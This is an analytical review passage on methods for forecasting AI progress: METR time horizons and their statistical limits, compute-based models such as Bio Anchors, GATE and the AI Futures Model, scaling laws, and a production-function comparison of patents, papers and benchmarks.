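In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra's median forecast in January was 24 hours, which METR's test at the time could not reliably measure.

METR can locate the point where the curve crosses 50% only if it has enough tasks that a model fails. Version 1.1 doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only to 31, and METR timed people on just five of them. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon covers a 12-fold range. The 95% interval for the slowest forecast in the table above covers about a 50-fold range, even though it treats the starting horizon as exactly known, so a forecast that started from Opus 4.6 would have to be wider still.

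With so few hard tasks left, the estimates depend more on the statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the fitting procedure. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. The 80% horizon is even less reliable. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons explains that the curve has only two parameters, so the 80% point is not a separate measurement. Improvement on very hard tasks flattens a model's curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if the model has become no worse at any task.

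### Equal multiples, unequal gains

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible difficulty curve to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. On all twelve of their scoring measures, their curves were also better on average than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit.

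Most of that gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which is where the recent trend starts. GPT-4's horizon in version 1.1 is 3.5 minutes, in the flat stretch, where models of similar ability can get very different horizons. If the right figure were 10 minutes, the average k between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would be 1.3 instead of 1.7. The choice of curve made almost no difference for the strongest models, so this problem affects a forecast's starting level less than its rate.

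Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results supports METR's published trend line. Their method also gives each AI system an ability score that isn't measured in hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks, though its values in hours are only approximate. But like Ho and colleagues' index, an ability score has no natural zero, so it can't be said to double unless it is converted to hours.

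The same uncertainty affects longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond the longest tasks in version 1.1. If it flattened again, a small improvement in models would greatly lengthen the horizon, but if it rose steeply, the horizon would nearly stop growing even with models improving as fast as before.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, recalculated the horizons to allow for failed human attempts, small samples and tasks that no human completed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the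 doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same number shifts the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, though ErnestScribbler could not test this. Their times would be too short, so recent horizons would be too low and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. The effect is probably modest. If the error reached a factor of two over three years, k would rise by 0.23, while the choice of starting year moves it by more than 1.5.

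Cotra also questioned whether very long tasks exist at all. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last. A month of software work divides more easily, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. METR already excludes work that people can trivially split, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might complete a project of any size, and a horizon of 1,000 hours would add little. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing it cleanly may itself be a two-month task.

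### Work that no program can score

Automatic scoring makes the horizon measurable, but it limits the test to the kind of work that AI learns fastest. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and therefore works best where a computer can quickly confirm success. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

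METR's November update included two kinds of task that need judgement, which METR chose because AI research needs it too. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These are only two kinds of task, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that models fell short on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models tested, which included the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

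The sharpest criticism comes from Naam (2026), whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

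These ratios overstate the problems with METR's measurements. Naam's 26.7 hours is converted from Epoch AI's capability index, not measured by METR. The comparison also uses the 80% horizon, the less reliable of METR's two horizons, which Moss thinks is wrong by a factor of about ten. METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. Still, a factor of 33 is too large for the curve alone to explain, and it would be badly wrong to read a 40-hour horizon as a week of an employee's work.

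A constant gap would not affect a forecast of the rate, for the same reason that a constant error in human times does not. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continued, k would be lower for real work than for tests. But four months is too short to establish this. At k = 1.19, the logarithm of the horizon should grow by 0.40 over four months, and with a volatility of 0.92 the typical shock is 0.53, so a year of normal progress could easily include four months this slow.

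## Forecasting AI from computing power

The time horizon trend has only one input, the date. If a chip shortage halved the growth of AI training next year, extending METR's line would still give the same horizon for next December. Forecasters who start from computing power use an input that developers have to pay for. They estimate how much computation it takes to train a system with a certain capability, project how much the leading developers will be able to afford each year, and read off the date when the second number reaches the first. With steady growth, the wait in years is

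$$t = \frac{\ln(T/C)}{k}$$

C is the computation used in the largest training run today, T is the computation the capability requires, and k is the yearly exponential growth rate of C. If T is a million times C, the wait is 10.8 years at k = 1.28 (3.6-fold growth a year) and 5.8 years at k = 2.37 (10.7-fold growth a year).

In 1976, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated that the human visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the vision systems of the day. At the pace of Moore's law, computers would close that gap in about 40 years. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, call this forecast remarkably accurate, given how well vision systems worked by 2016. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, but in 1999 moved the date to 2040.

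### From computation to prediction error

The case for expecting more computation to produce better AI rests on scaling laws, simple functions that predict a model's performance from a few totals, such as its number of parameters and the amount of data it trains on. For language models, performance means the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and co-authors found in 2020 that the loss falls roughly as a power of computation:

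$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Doubling the computation lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%. Because these gains are regular, a developer can train a few small models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. Kaplan still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

No such law covers the next step, from loss to useful ability. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began resolving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity, the effective number of equally likely word fragments the model is choosing among, fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A forecaster could not have predicted from the scaling law that models would begin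 resolving open mathematical problems at a perplexity near 2.1.

Reinforcement learning weakens the link further, as GPT-4o and o3 showed by scoring differently at roughly the same loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's data, lists GPT-4.5 with a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss still matters when the later training is similar. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are both non-reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 had a lower loss (0.876 against 0.904) and scored ten points higher.

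### Biological anchors

No law connects loss to ability, so Ajeya Cotra took the threshold from biology in a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with 2020 methods, using several reference points. Some started from the computing capacity of the human brain and varied how far ahead the system would have to plan, from seconds to years. The most extreme counted all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution. Cotra combined these guesses into one weighted probability distribution, then projected spending on training, the price of computation and algorithmic progress. The median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

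Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from early 2026, checks the growth rates using a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the projections with Epoch AI's later data. The first forecast in the table below follows from the other two.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8-fold (k = 1.0) | 3.6-fold (k = 1.3) |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold (k = 0.3) | 3.0-fold (k = 1.1) |
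| Effective compute | 3.6-fold (k = 1.3) | 10.7-fold (k = 2.4) |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, although they were made years before the boom in data centres. About three quarters of the error in k came from algorithmic progress, the component on which Cotra admitted spending the least time. That estimate relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less computation to match a 2012 result in image recognition, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test such as image recognition. Cotra should have assumed faster progress, because methods improve faster on hard tasks than on tasks that AI has largely mastered, and AI was coming close to mastering image recognition.

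Cotra lowered her median forecast to 2040 in 2022. The researcher Tom Davidson published a successor to Bio Anchors in 2023, and when Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it, its forecast moved from the early 2040s to 2030.

The Bio Anchors forecast depends more on its growth rates than on its anchors, which drew most of the criticism because they seemed arbitrary. The threshold was about twelve powers of ten away. A tenfold error in it moves the date by 1.8 years at the forecast growth rate and by one year at the actual rate. Replacing the forecast rate with the actual one shortens the whole wait from about 22 years to under 12. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn objected that Cotra had entered uncertain quantities such as algorithmic progress as single values, which made the forecast overconfident. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider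 most likely.

The threshold remains untested. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds, but they don't match people in general, which rules out the lowest of the brain-based anchors. Nobody can say whether the others are right until an AI system does match people in general.

### One number for better methods

Compute-based models since Bio Anchors have relied on effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. Estimates of how fast methods improve differ widely. Erdil and colleagues collected the first three estimates below, and Ho and colleagues estimated the last, a sixfold yearly gain.

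| Measured on | Required computation halves every | k |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2020 estimate | 16 months | 0.52 |
| Image recognition, 2022 estimate | 9 months | 0.92 |
| Language models, 2024 estimate | 8 months | 1.04 |
| Many benchmarks combined, 2025 estimate | 4.6 months | 1.8 |

With training compute growing at k = 1.28, the first row gives a total of 1.8 and the last gives 3.1. At those rates, a millionfold gap would take 7.7 and 4.5 years to close, respectively.

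A single number may also be the wrong kind of summary. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so their contribution to effective compute depends on the size of the run. In a hypothetical example, a method saves 10% at one scale and makes training four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Erdil and colleagues add that some methods mainly reduce the compute needed for existing abilities. For example, a small model can learn to imitate a large one with a fraction of the compute, but that does little to extend what the best models can do.

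### GATE: computation inside an economic model

Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI built effective compute into a model of the world economy called GATE. Each year a planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. A dollar spent on chips buys H × S units of effective compute, where H is hardware performance per dollar and S is the gain from better software. Research raises both, but only the software gains apply to chips already installed.

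The planner then splits effective compute between training models and running them. Running a model for longer can partly replace training a bigger one:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_T \times \iota^{1/m}$$

Here C_T is the size of the largest training run, ι is the multiple of extra computation used when the model runs, and m is 2 by default. Running a model with 100 times as much computation therefore counts the same as making the training run 10 times larger. The default ceiling for ι is 100,000, which is equivalent to a training run about 300 times larger.

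Finally, GATE converts this total into the share of economic tasks that AI can do. The share stays at 10% until the total reaches about 10^30.6 operations. Each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do every task at 10^36.5. With median settings, GATE reaches this point in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

GATE takes its threshold of 10^36.5 from Bio Anchors and gives a plausible range of 10^33 to 10^41. The units may not match, because the Bio Anchors figure assumed 2020 methods, while GATE measures effective compute relative to the methods of early 2025, and its parameter list describes no conversion. If the GATE team made none, the threshold is too high by five years of algorithmic progress. At threefold a year, that is a factor of 243, or roughly two years of growth in effective compute.

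### The AI Futures Model and its changing anchors

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its model on a benchmark instead of the brain. The model forecasts a narrower milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The forecasters first choose the time horizon that an automated coder would need. They then estimate how the horizon grows with effective compute and extend that curve to find how much effective compute the chosen horizon requires. To estimate when developers will reach that amount, they simulate chips, researchers and AI's own contribution to research. Extending METR's trend line over calendar time would instead assume that chips and researchers keep growing at the same rates and that AI never speeds up its own development.

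The results are sensitive to both the equations and the inputs. When the group rebuilt its model in December 2025, its forecast date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, mainly because the group assumed a smaller boost from partly automated research. In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave new medians, which the group revised again in August.

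| Median date for an automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The group had switched to METR's version 1.1 and added new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4 (k from 1.5 to 2.1), and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

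In a simple extrapolation, going from a two-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes ten doublings, so if each arrives 1.5 months sooner, the date comes 15 months earlier. Lowering the requirement threefold removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six more months. The faster doubling time came mostly from data, while the lower requirement was a judgement about what kind of AI could replace a staff of engineers. That requirement applies to the 80% horizon, the less reliable of METR's two measures.

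By August the group considered the time horizon a weak anchor. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Researchers also disagree about whether doublings of the horizon will get easier as effective compute grows, and the answer alone can change the forecast date a great deal. The group therefore added two other ways to set the threshold.

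The one they prefer is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus one:

$$\text{months} = d \times \log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

U₀ is the uplift today, U_AC is the uplift of an automated coder, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated U₀ at 2, U_AC at 20 and d at 5. The gap is then 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028.

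The least reliable estimate is today's uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, starting from 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, while starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant bias would distort the estimated doubling time less than it would distort the estimated starting level.

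The third anchor is revenue. The group fits a curve relating AI capability to the yearly revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. It then guesses how much the leading company would earn when it first has an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside to serve customers.

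All three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the thresholds and used the same simulation of effective compute to convert them into dates. The forecasters also still disagree. In August, Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles were June 2027 and October 2070, and Kokotajlo's were January 2027 and April 2030. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In November the group moved its forecasts earlier again.

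### How fast training compute is growing

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. That is an annual exponential growth rate (k) of 1.4 to 1.7, slightly above the 1.28 in Crox's comparison. Developers increased computation by spending more, buying better chips and running them for longer. Chip performance per dollar has grown at k = 0.40, so if the total is 1.28, higher spending and longer training runs contributed about 0.88, or 2.4-fold growth a year.

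Neither training time nor spending can grow at that rate indefinitely. A training run that lasted for years would be using outdated methods by the time it finished, and company budgets eventually limit spending. The supply of chips is already growing more slowly than the largest training runs did. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (k = 0.92), after a surge in 2023. If the largest run grew 3.6-fold a year while capacity grew 2.5-fold, its share of the world's AI chips would rise by 44% every year. Developers also need chips for experiments and customers, so the growth of training runs must eventually fall towards that of the chip supply.

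Chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, and GATE includes the extra cost of expanding too quickly. Under its default formula, adding as much computing capacity in one year as already exists costs about ten times what it would without bottlenecks. Shortages of energy and trained researchers could also slow growth.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how slower growth in computing power would affect AI's time horizon. In the model, the horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, and better algorithms depend on experiments, which also use computing power. A slowdown therefore reduces the horizon's growth in two ways. In the simplest case, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to k, the growth rate of computing power, so a fall in k from 1.5 to 0.92 would stretch a seven-month doubling time to more than eleven months. The model excludes the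 possibility that AI could speed up its own development without more chips.

Recent evidence does not fit simple proportionality between computing power and AI progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, although growth in chip sales had slowed by then. Anthropic's training runs are also smaller than many people assumed. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train. GATE put the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 operations, so the models that advanced the frontier used less than twice as much computation.

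The rest of the gain must have come from other sources, such as better methods and data. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share of AI progress due to algorithms at perhaps 60 to 80%. Epoch AI's growth rates imply 46%, since algorithmic progress accounts for 1.1 of a total k of 2.4. If the higher share is right, a forecast based mainly on chips leaves out the source of most current AI progress.

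### A cause, but no observed threshold

A compute-based model represents a causal chain from spending to chips to training runs, so an analyst can change one step and recalculate the forecast date. With patent centrality or cost trends, if investors halved their spending on AI, the estimated rate of improvement would stay the same until new patents or prices changed it. Wright's law responds to production, but it predicts only the cost of a product that people already make. Compute-based models are therefore the most useful of these methods for questions about investment or export controls, provided that they are right about how effective compute affects ability.

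That link depends on a threshold that no one has observed. Farmer and Lafond could test their forecasts against past solar module prices because those prices were available for every year, but there is no earlier automated coder against which to test an estimate of the computation one needs. GATE's range for the computation required for full automation spans eight powers of ten, which would take about eight years to cross if computation grew 10.7-fold a year and more than 14 years if it grew 3.6-fold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that trends in computing power have real predictive value, but that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against and that nobody has independently validated its most influential models.

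Forecasters can still test the inputs one at a time, as Crox did. Chip performance per dollar is an ordinary cost series, which general forecasting models can predict with a known margin of error. But it accounts for only about 0.4 of the 2.4 by which effective compute has been growing. Spending and longer runs account for about 0.9, and better methods for 1.1. For spending, run length and methods, forecasters have no record of dozens of other technologies from which to estimate their likely errors.

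## Patents, benchmarks and computing power compared in one model

Forecasts from computing power depend on a threshold that no AI system has reached, but past data can show how much AI research has produced as computing power grew. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) compare computing power with patents, papers and benchmark results over five decades. Computing power doubled about every two years (k = 0.35), while the yearly number of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten (k = 0.07). Douglas and Verstyuk explain the gap with a standard economic equation in which research needs people as well as computers.

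### Two inputs and six outputs

The computing input, K, is the total speed of the computers in use in the United States. Douglas and Verstyuk divide each year's private investment in computers by that year's price of computing speed, then add the result to the existing stock after subtracting depreciation. Nearly all the growth in K comes from the falling price. The labour input, L, is the number of computer systems analysts and computer scientists in US census data. Both series include much that is unrelated to AI. This doesn't matter if AI's share of each stays constant, because including the rest then changes the level of the series but not its growth rate.

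Two of the outputs are the number of papers that the Web of Science database files under AI and the number of patents that match "artificial intelligence" in Espacenet, the European Patent Office's worldwide database. Three others each measure performance on a single task. The chess measure is the Elo rating of the best program. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning, so doubling the odds takes about 120 points. The language measure is perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, and the image measure is accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

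The sixth output is an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built because single benchmarks make poor long-run measures. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) found in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that progress on individual benchmarks follows several patterns and can come in unforeseen bursts. The index covers 8,858 combinations of task and dataset from the website Papers With Code, such as English–German translation on one test set. Only 1,106 of them had ten or more results.

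Each day's rise in the index is the average improvement among the records broken that day, multiplied by the number of those records and divided by the number of benchmarks added in the past year. Benchmarks with more entries count for more in the average. Suppose one record rises from 80% to 84% on a benchmark with 30 entries, and another from 50% to 60% on a benchmark with ten. The improvements are 5% and 20%, and their weighted average is 8.75%. If researchers added 100 benchmarks in the past year, the index rises by 8.75% × 2/100, or about 0.18%.

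This design lets the index keep growing after individual benchmarks reach their ceilings, but its growth rate depends on arbitrary choices. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% counts as a 1% improvement, but the same change counts as a 50% improvement if the benchmark reports errors, which fall from 2% to 1%. Douglas and Verstyuk also defined seven candidate measures and preferred this one. Two of the others divide by all existing benchmarks, which can only make the index grow more slowly.

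They say others can extend the index into the future, but this has become harder. Papers With Code shut down in July 2025, according to the online education company Coursera, although its data remain public. Niels, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, has been rebuilding the site with AI agents that read papers and compile the results.

### From a two-year doubling to a ten-year doubling

A production function is an equation that relates the output of an activity to its inputs. Douglas and Verstyuk use the most common type, named after Cobb and Douglas:

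$$Y = A\,K^{0.2}\,L^{0.8}$$

Y is research output and A is productivity, which covers everything the two inputs leave out. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Doubling computing power multiplies output by 2^0.2, or 1.15, while doubling the number of researchers multiplies it by 2^0.8, or 1.74. If the number of researchers and productivity stay the same, doubling output takes 32 times as much computing power, since 32^0.2 = 2. That is five doublings, or ten years at two years each.

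The exponents come from data on pay. In a competitive market where managers choose the best mix of inputs, each input's share of income equals its exponent. In 2017, the US scientific research and development industry paid about 80% of its value added (roughly, sales minus purchases from other firms) to employees. The remaining 20% gives an exponent of 0.2 for computing power. For the whole US economy, the remainder is about 45%. Douglas and Verstyuk did not adjust the 0.2 to fit the AI data. For each output, they estimated only the average of A, which moves the predicted line up or down without changing its slope.

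In growth rates, the equation becomes

$$k_Y = k_A + 0.2\,k_K + 0.8\,k_L$$

so the ten-year doubling follows only if the number of researchers stays constant. In fact it grew faster than total employment, though much more slowly after 2000. If the number of researchers rose at k = 0.05, for example, they would add 0.04 to the growth of output, which would then double in just over six years. For papers to double only every ten years, productivity would have to fall by about 4% a year.

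### How well the equation fits

The table gives the doubling times and R², the share of the variation in each output that the equation accounts for.

| Output | Doubling time | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | about 10 years | 26 | 0.88 |
| Patents | about 10 years; 2.5–3 years since 2012 | 25 | 0.93 |
| Benchmark index | 2.5–3 years | 14 | 0.73 |
| Chess rating | 2.5–3 years | 22 | 0.79 |
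| Language benchmark | 2.5–3 years | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image benchmark | 2.5–3 years | 12 | 0.66 |

These R² values make the model look more accurate than it is. If a measure grows perfectly exponentially and a model predicts half its true growth rate, R², as usually calculated, is still 0.75 when the model's line passes through the middle of the data. The values for the four performance measures are all close to that. Douglas and Verstyuk report that papers and patents mostly fell below the model's predictions in the last decade, while performance, especially in chess, grew faster than predicted. The model's line runs between the two groups of measures and has the wrong slope for both.

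The long period adds less evidence than it seems to. The data have one observation per decade before 2000 and one per year afterwards, so only about three of the 26 observations for papers predate 2000. Douglas and Verstyuk remark that the "AI winters" of 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, when funding was scarce, do not stand out as exceptions, but data this sparse could hardly show them.

The two rates for patents are also hard to reconcile with steady growth. If patents doubled every ten years on average between 1970 and 2022, but every 2.5 to 3 years after 2012, they must have doubled only about every 25 years before 2012. The ten-year figure therefore averages decades of slow growth with a short period of fast growth.

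Scores on the language and image benchmarks run from 0 to 1, so they can't double once they pass 50%, and a doubling time can describe only part of their history. The combined index that Ho and colleagues built has no such ceiling, but its zero point is arbitrary, so it has no meaningful doubling time either.

### Computing power for AI, and the 0.2

The equation assumes that AI's share of all computing power stays constant, which Douglas and Verstyuk themselves doubt. Nvidia's revenue equalled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If AI's share rose sixfold over those years, its computing power grew at k = 0.50 instead of 0.35. The training compute of milestone AI models grew much faster, doubling every six months between 2010 and 2022 (k = 1.39). Douglas and Verstyuk note that using this rate would improve the fit for the benchmark index but not for papers.

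The 0.2 is also open to question, because AI companies spend differently from an average research firm. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and other expenses, so computing made up at least 59% of the two combined. It also estimates that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent about 3 times and 2.5 times as much on research computing as on staff, respectively. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also uses computing's share of research spending to estimate how strongly research effort responds to better AI.

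Spending shares match the exponents only if firms have already found the best mix of inputs, which is doubtful for companies growing this fast. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated the exponents directly from 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021, using the computing power behind each model and a measure of its team's skill. For image classification, the exponent was 0.11 to 0.14 for computing and 0.25 to 0.35 for skill. Computing therefore makes up 24% to 36% of the sum of the two exponents, a higher share than in most US research, where it is generally below 20%.

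The next table repeats the ten-year calculation with these alternatives, keeping the number of researchers and their productivity constant. The last row uses the growth of the world's AI chip capacity since 2022, which was 3.3-fold a year according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

| Computing power | Its k | Exponent | k of output | Doubling time |
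|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US computers | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 10 years |
| Adjusted for Nvidia's growing share | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 7 years |
| All US computers | 0.35 | 0.30 (image classification) | 0.10 | 7 years |
| All US computers | 0.35 | 0.59 (Anthropic's spending) | 0.20 | 3.4 years |
| Milestone models, 2010–2022 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 2.5 years |
| AI chips since 2022 | 1.19 | 0.59 (Anthropic's spending) | 0.70 | 1 year |

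Each row has some justification, and together the rows cover every rate in the fit table and a much faster one. So the agreement between the two-year and ten-year doublings is weaker evidence than it appears, even though Douglas and Verstyuk did not tune the 0.2. The choice of exponent also affects their conclusion that AI needs more highly skilled researchers because extra researchers translate almost fully into output. With an exponent of 0.59 for computing, doubling the number of researchers would raise output by only a third.

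### The comparison with scaling laws

Scaling laws also relate computing power to results through an exponent, which Douglas and Verstyuk compare with the exponent in their own equation. The scaling exponent lies between 0.05 and 0.15 for most models and tasks, although one study of reinforcement learning found 0.6. They call the scaling exponent, roughly 0.1, remarkably similar to their own, roughly 0.2, and count the similarity as further evidence for their equation.

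They also give reasons for caution. A scaling law describes one type of model on one task, while the production function covers a whole field in which researchers keep inventing new models. The 0.2 is also probably too high, because it includes all costs other than pay, such as energy. And when exponents are small, a small difference between them changes the doubling time a lot. If computing power doubles every two years, output doubles every 13 years with an exponent of 0.15 and every 40 years with an exponent of 0.05. Forty years is four times the production function's ten, so the similar exponents are only weak confirmation.

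### What patent counts leave out

Douglas and Verstyuk count patents in this model, whereas the citation method measures their centrality, and the results for AI differ. Rezazadegan and colleagues ranked AI as a whole among technologies with k between 0.50 and 0.65, at least twice the growth rate of the number of AI patents since 2012.

According to Stanford HAI data, patent offices granted 3,866 AI patents in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, a doubling every 2.8 years (k = 0.25), which agrees with Douglas and Verstyuk's recent figure. China received 74% of the 2024 patents, up from less than 20% about a decade earlier, and the United States received 12%. But American patents attracted 52% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, partly because the US share of patents was larger in earlier years and inventors tend to cite patents from their own country.

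China's growth also affects the production function. The papers and patents come from the whole world, but both inputs, K and L, come from US statistics, so they leave out the Chinese researchers and computers behind most of the recent patents.

Douglas and Verstyuk's series for both inputs end in 2022, so the comparison misses most of what happened after ChatGPT. Since then, growth in the number of AI patents and papers has slowed, while progress in performance has sped up. In 2024, patents grew by 8.2% and papers by 6.3%, rates at which they would double in about nine and eleven years. Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Patent offices take years to grant patents, so the slowdown in patents may reflect activity in earlier years.

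### One field, several doubling times

The doubling times of Douglas and Verstyuk's measures of AI progress range from 2.5 to ten years. Over a decade, the number of papers doubles, while the performance measures grow 10- to 16-fold. METR's time horizon originally doubled every seven months, about four to five times as fast as those performance measures. The growth in papers is useful to a journal editor planning for future submissions, but an employer who wants to know what AI will be able to do needs a performance measure. Using a count of papers would lead the employer to badly underestimate progress, however closely the count fits a model.

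## Jumps, changes of trend and slowdowns

AI patents doubled about every 25 years before 2012 and about every three years afterwards. Extending the old rate in 2010 would have produced a poor forecast for 2020. People often call any such surprise a "discontinuity", but the word covers four different things, which damage a forecast in different ways.

| What happens | On a logarithmic chart | Error of a constant-rate forecast made beforehand |
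|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | The line steps up and keeps its slope | A fixed factor |
| Lasting change of rate | The line bends | Grows exponentially |
| Levelling off (S-curve) | The slope shrinks towards zero | Forecast becomes more and more too high |
| Effect of the scale | Sudden in one unit, steady in another | Depends on the unit |

Farmer and Lafond's random walk handles a jump well because each new forecast starts from the latest value, but it does badly when the rate of improvement changes because it carries the old slope forward.

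### Eighty-eight jumps in 38 trends

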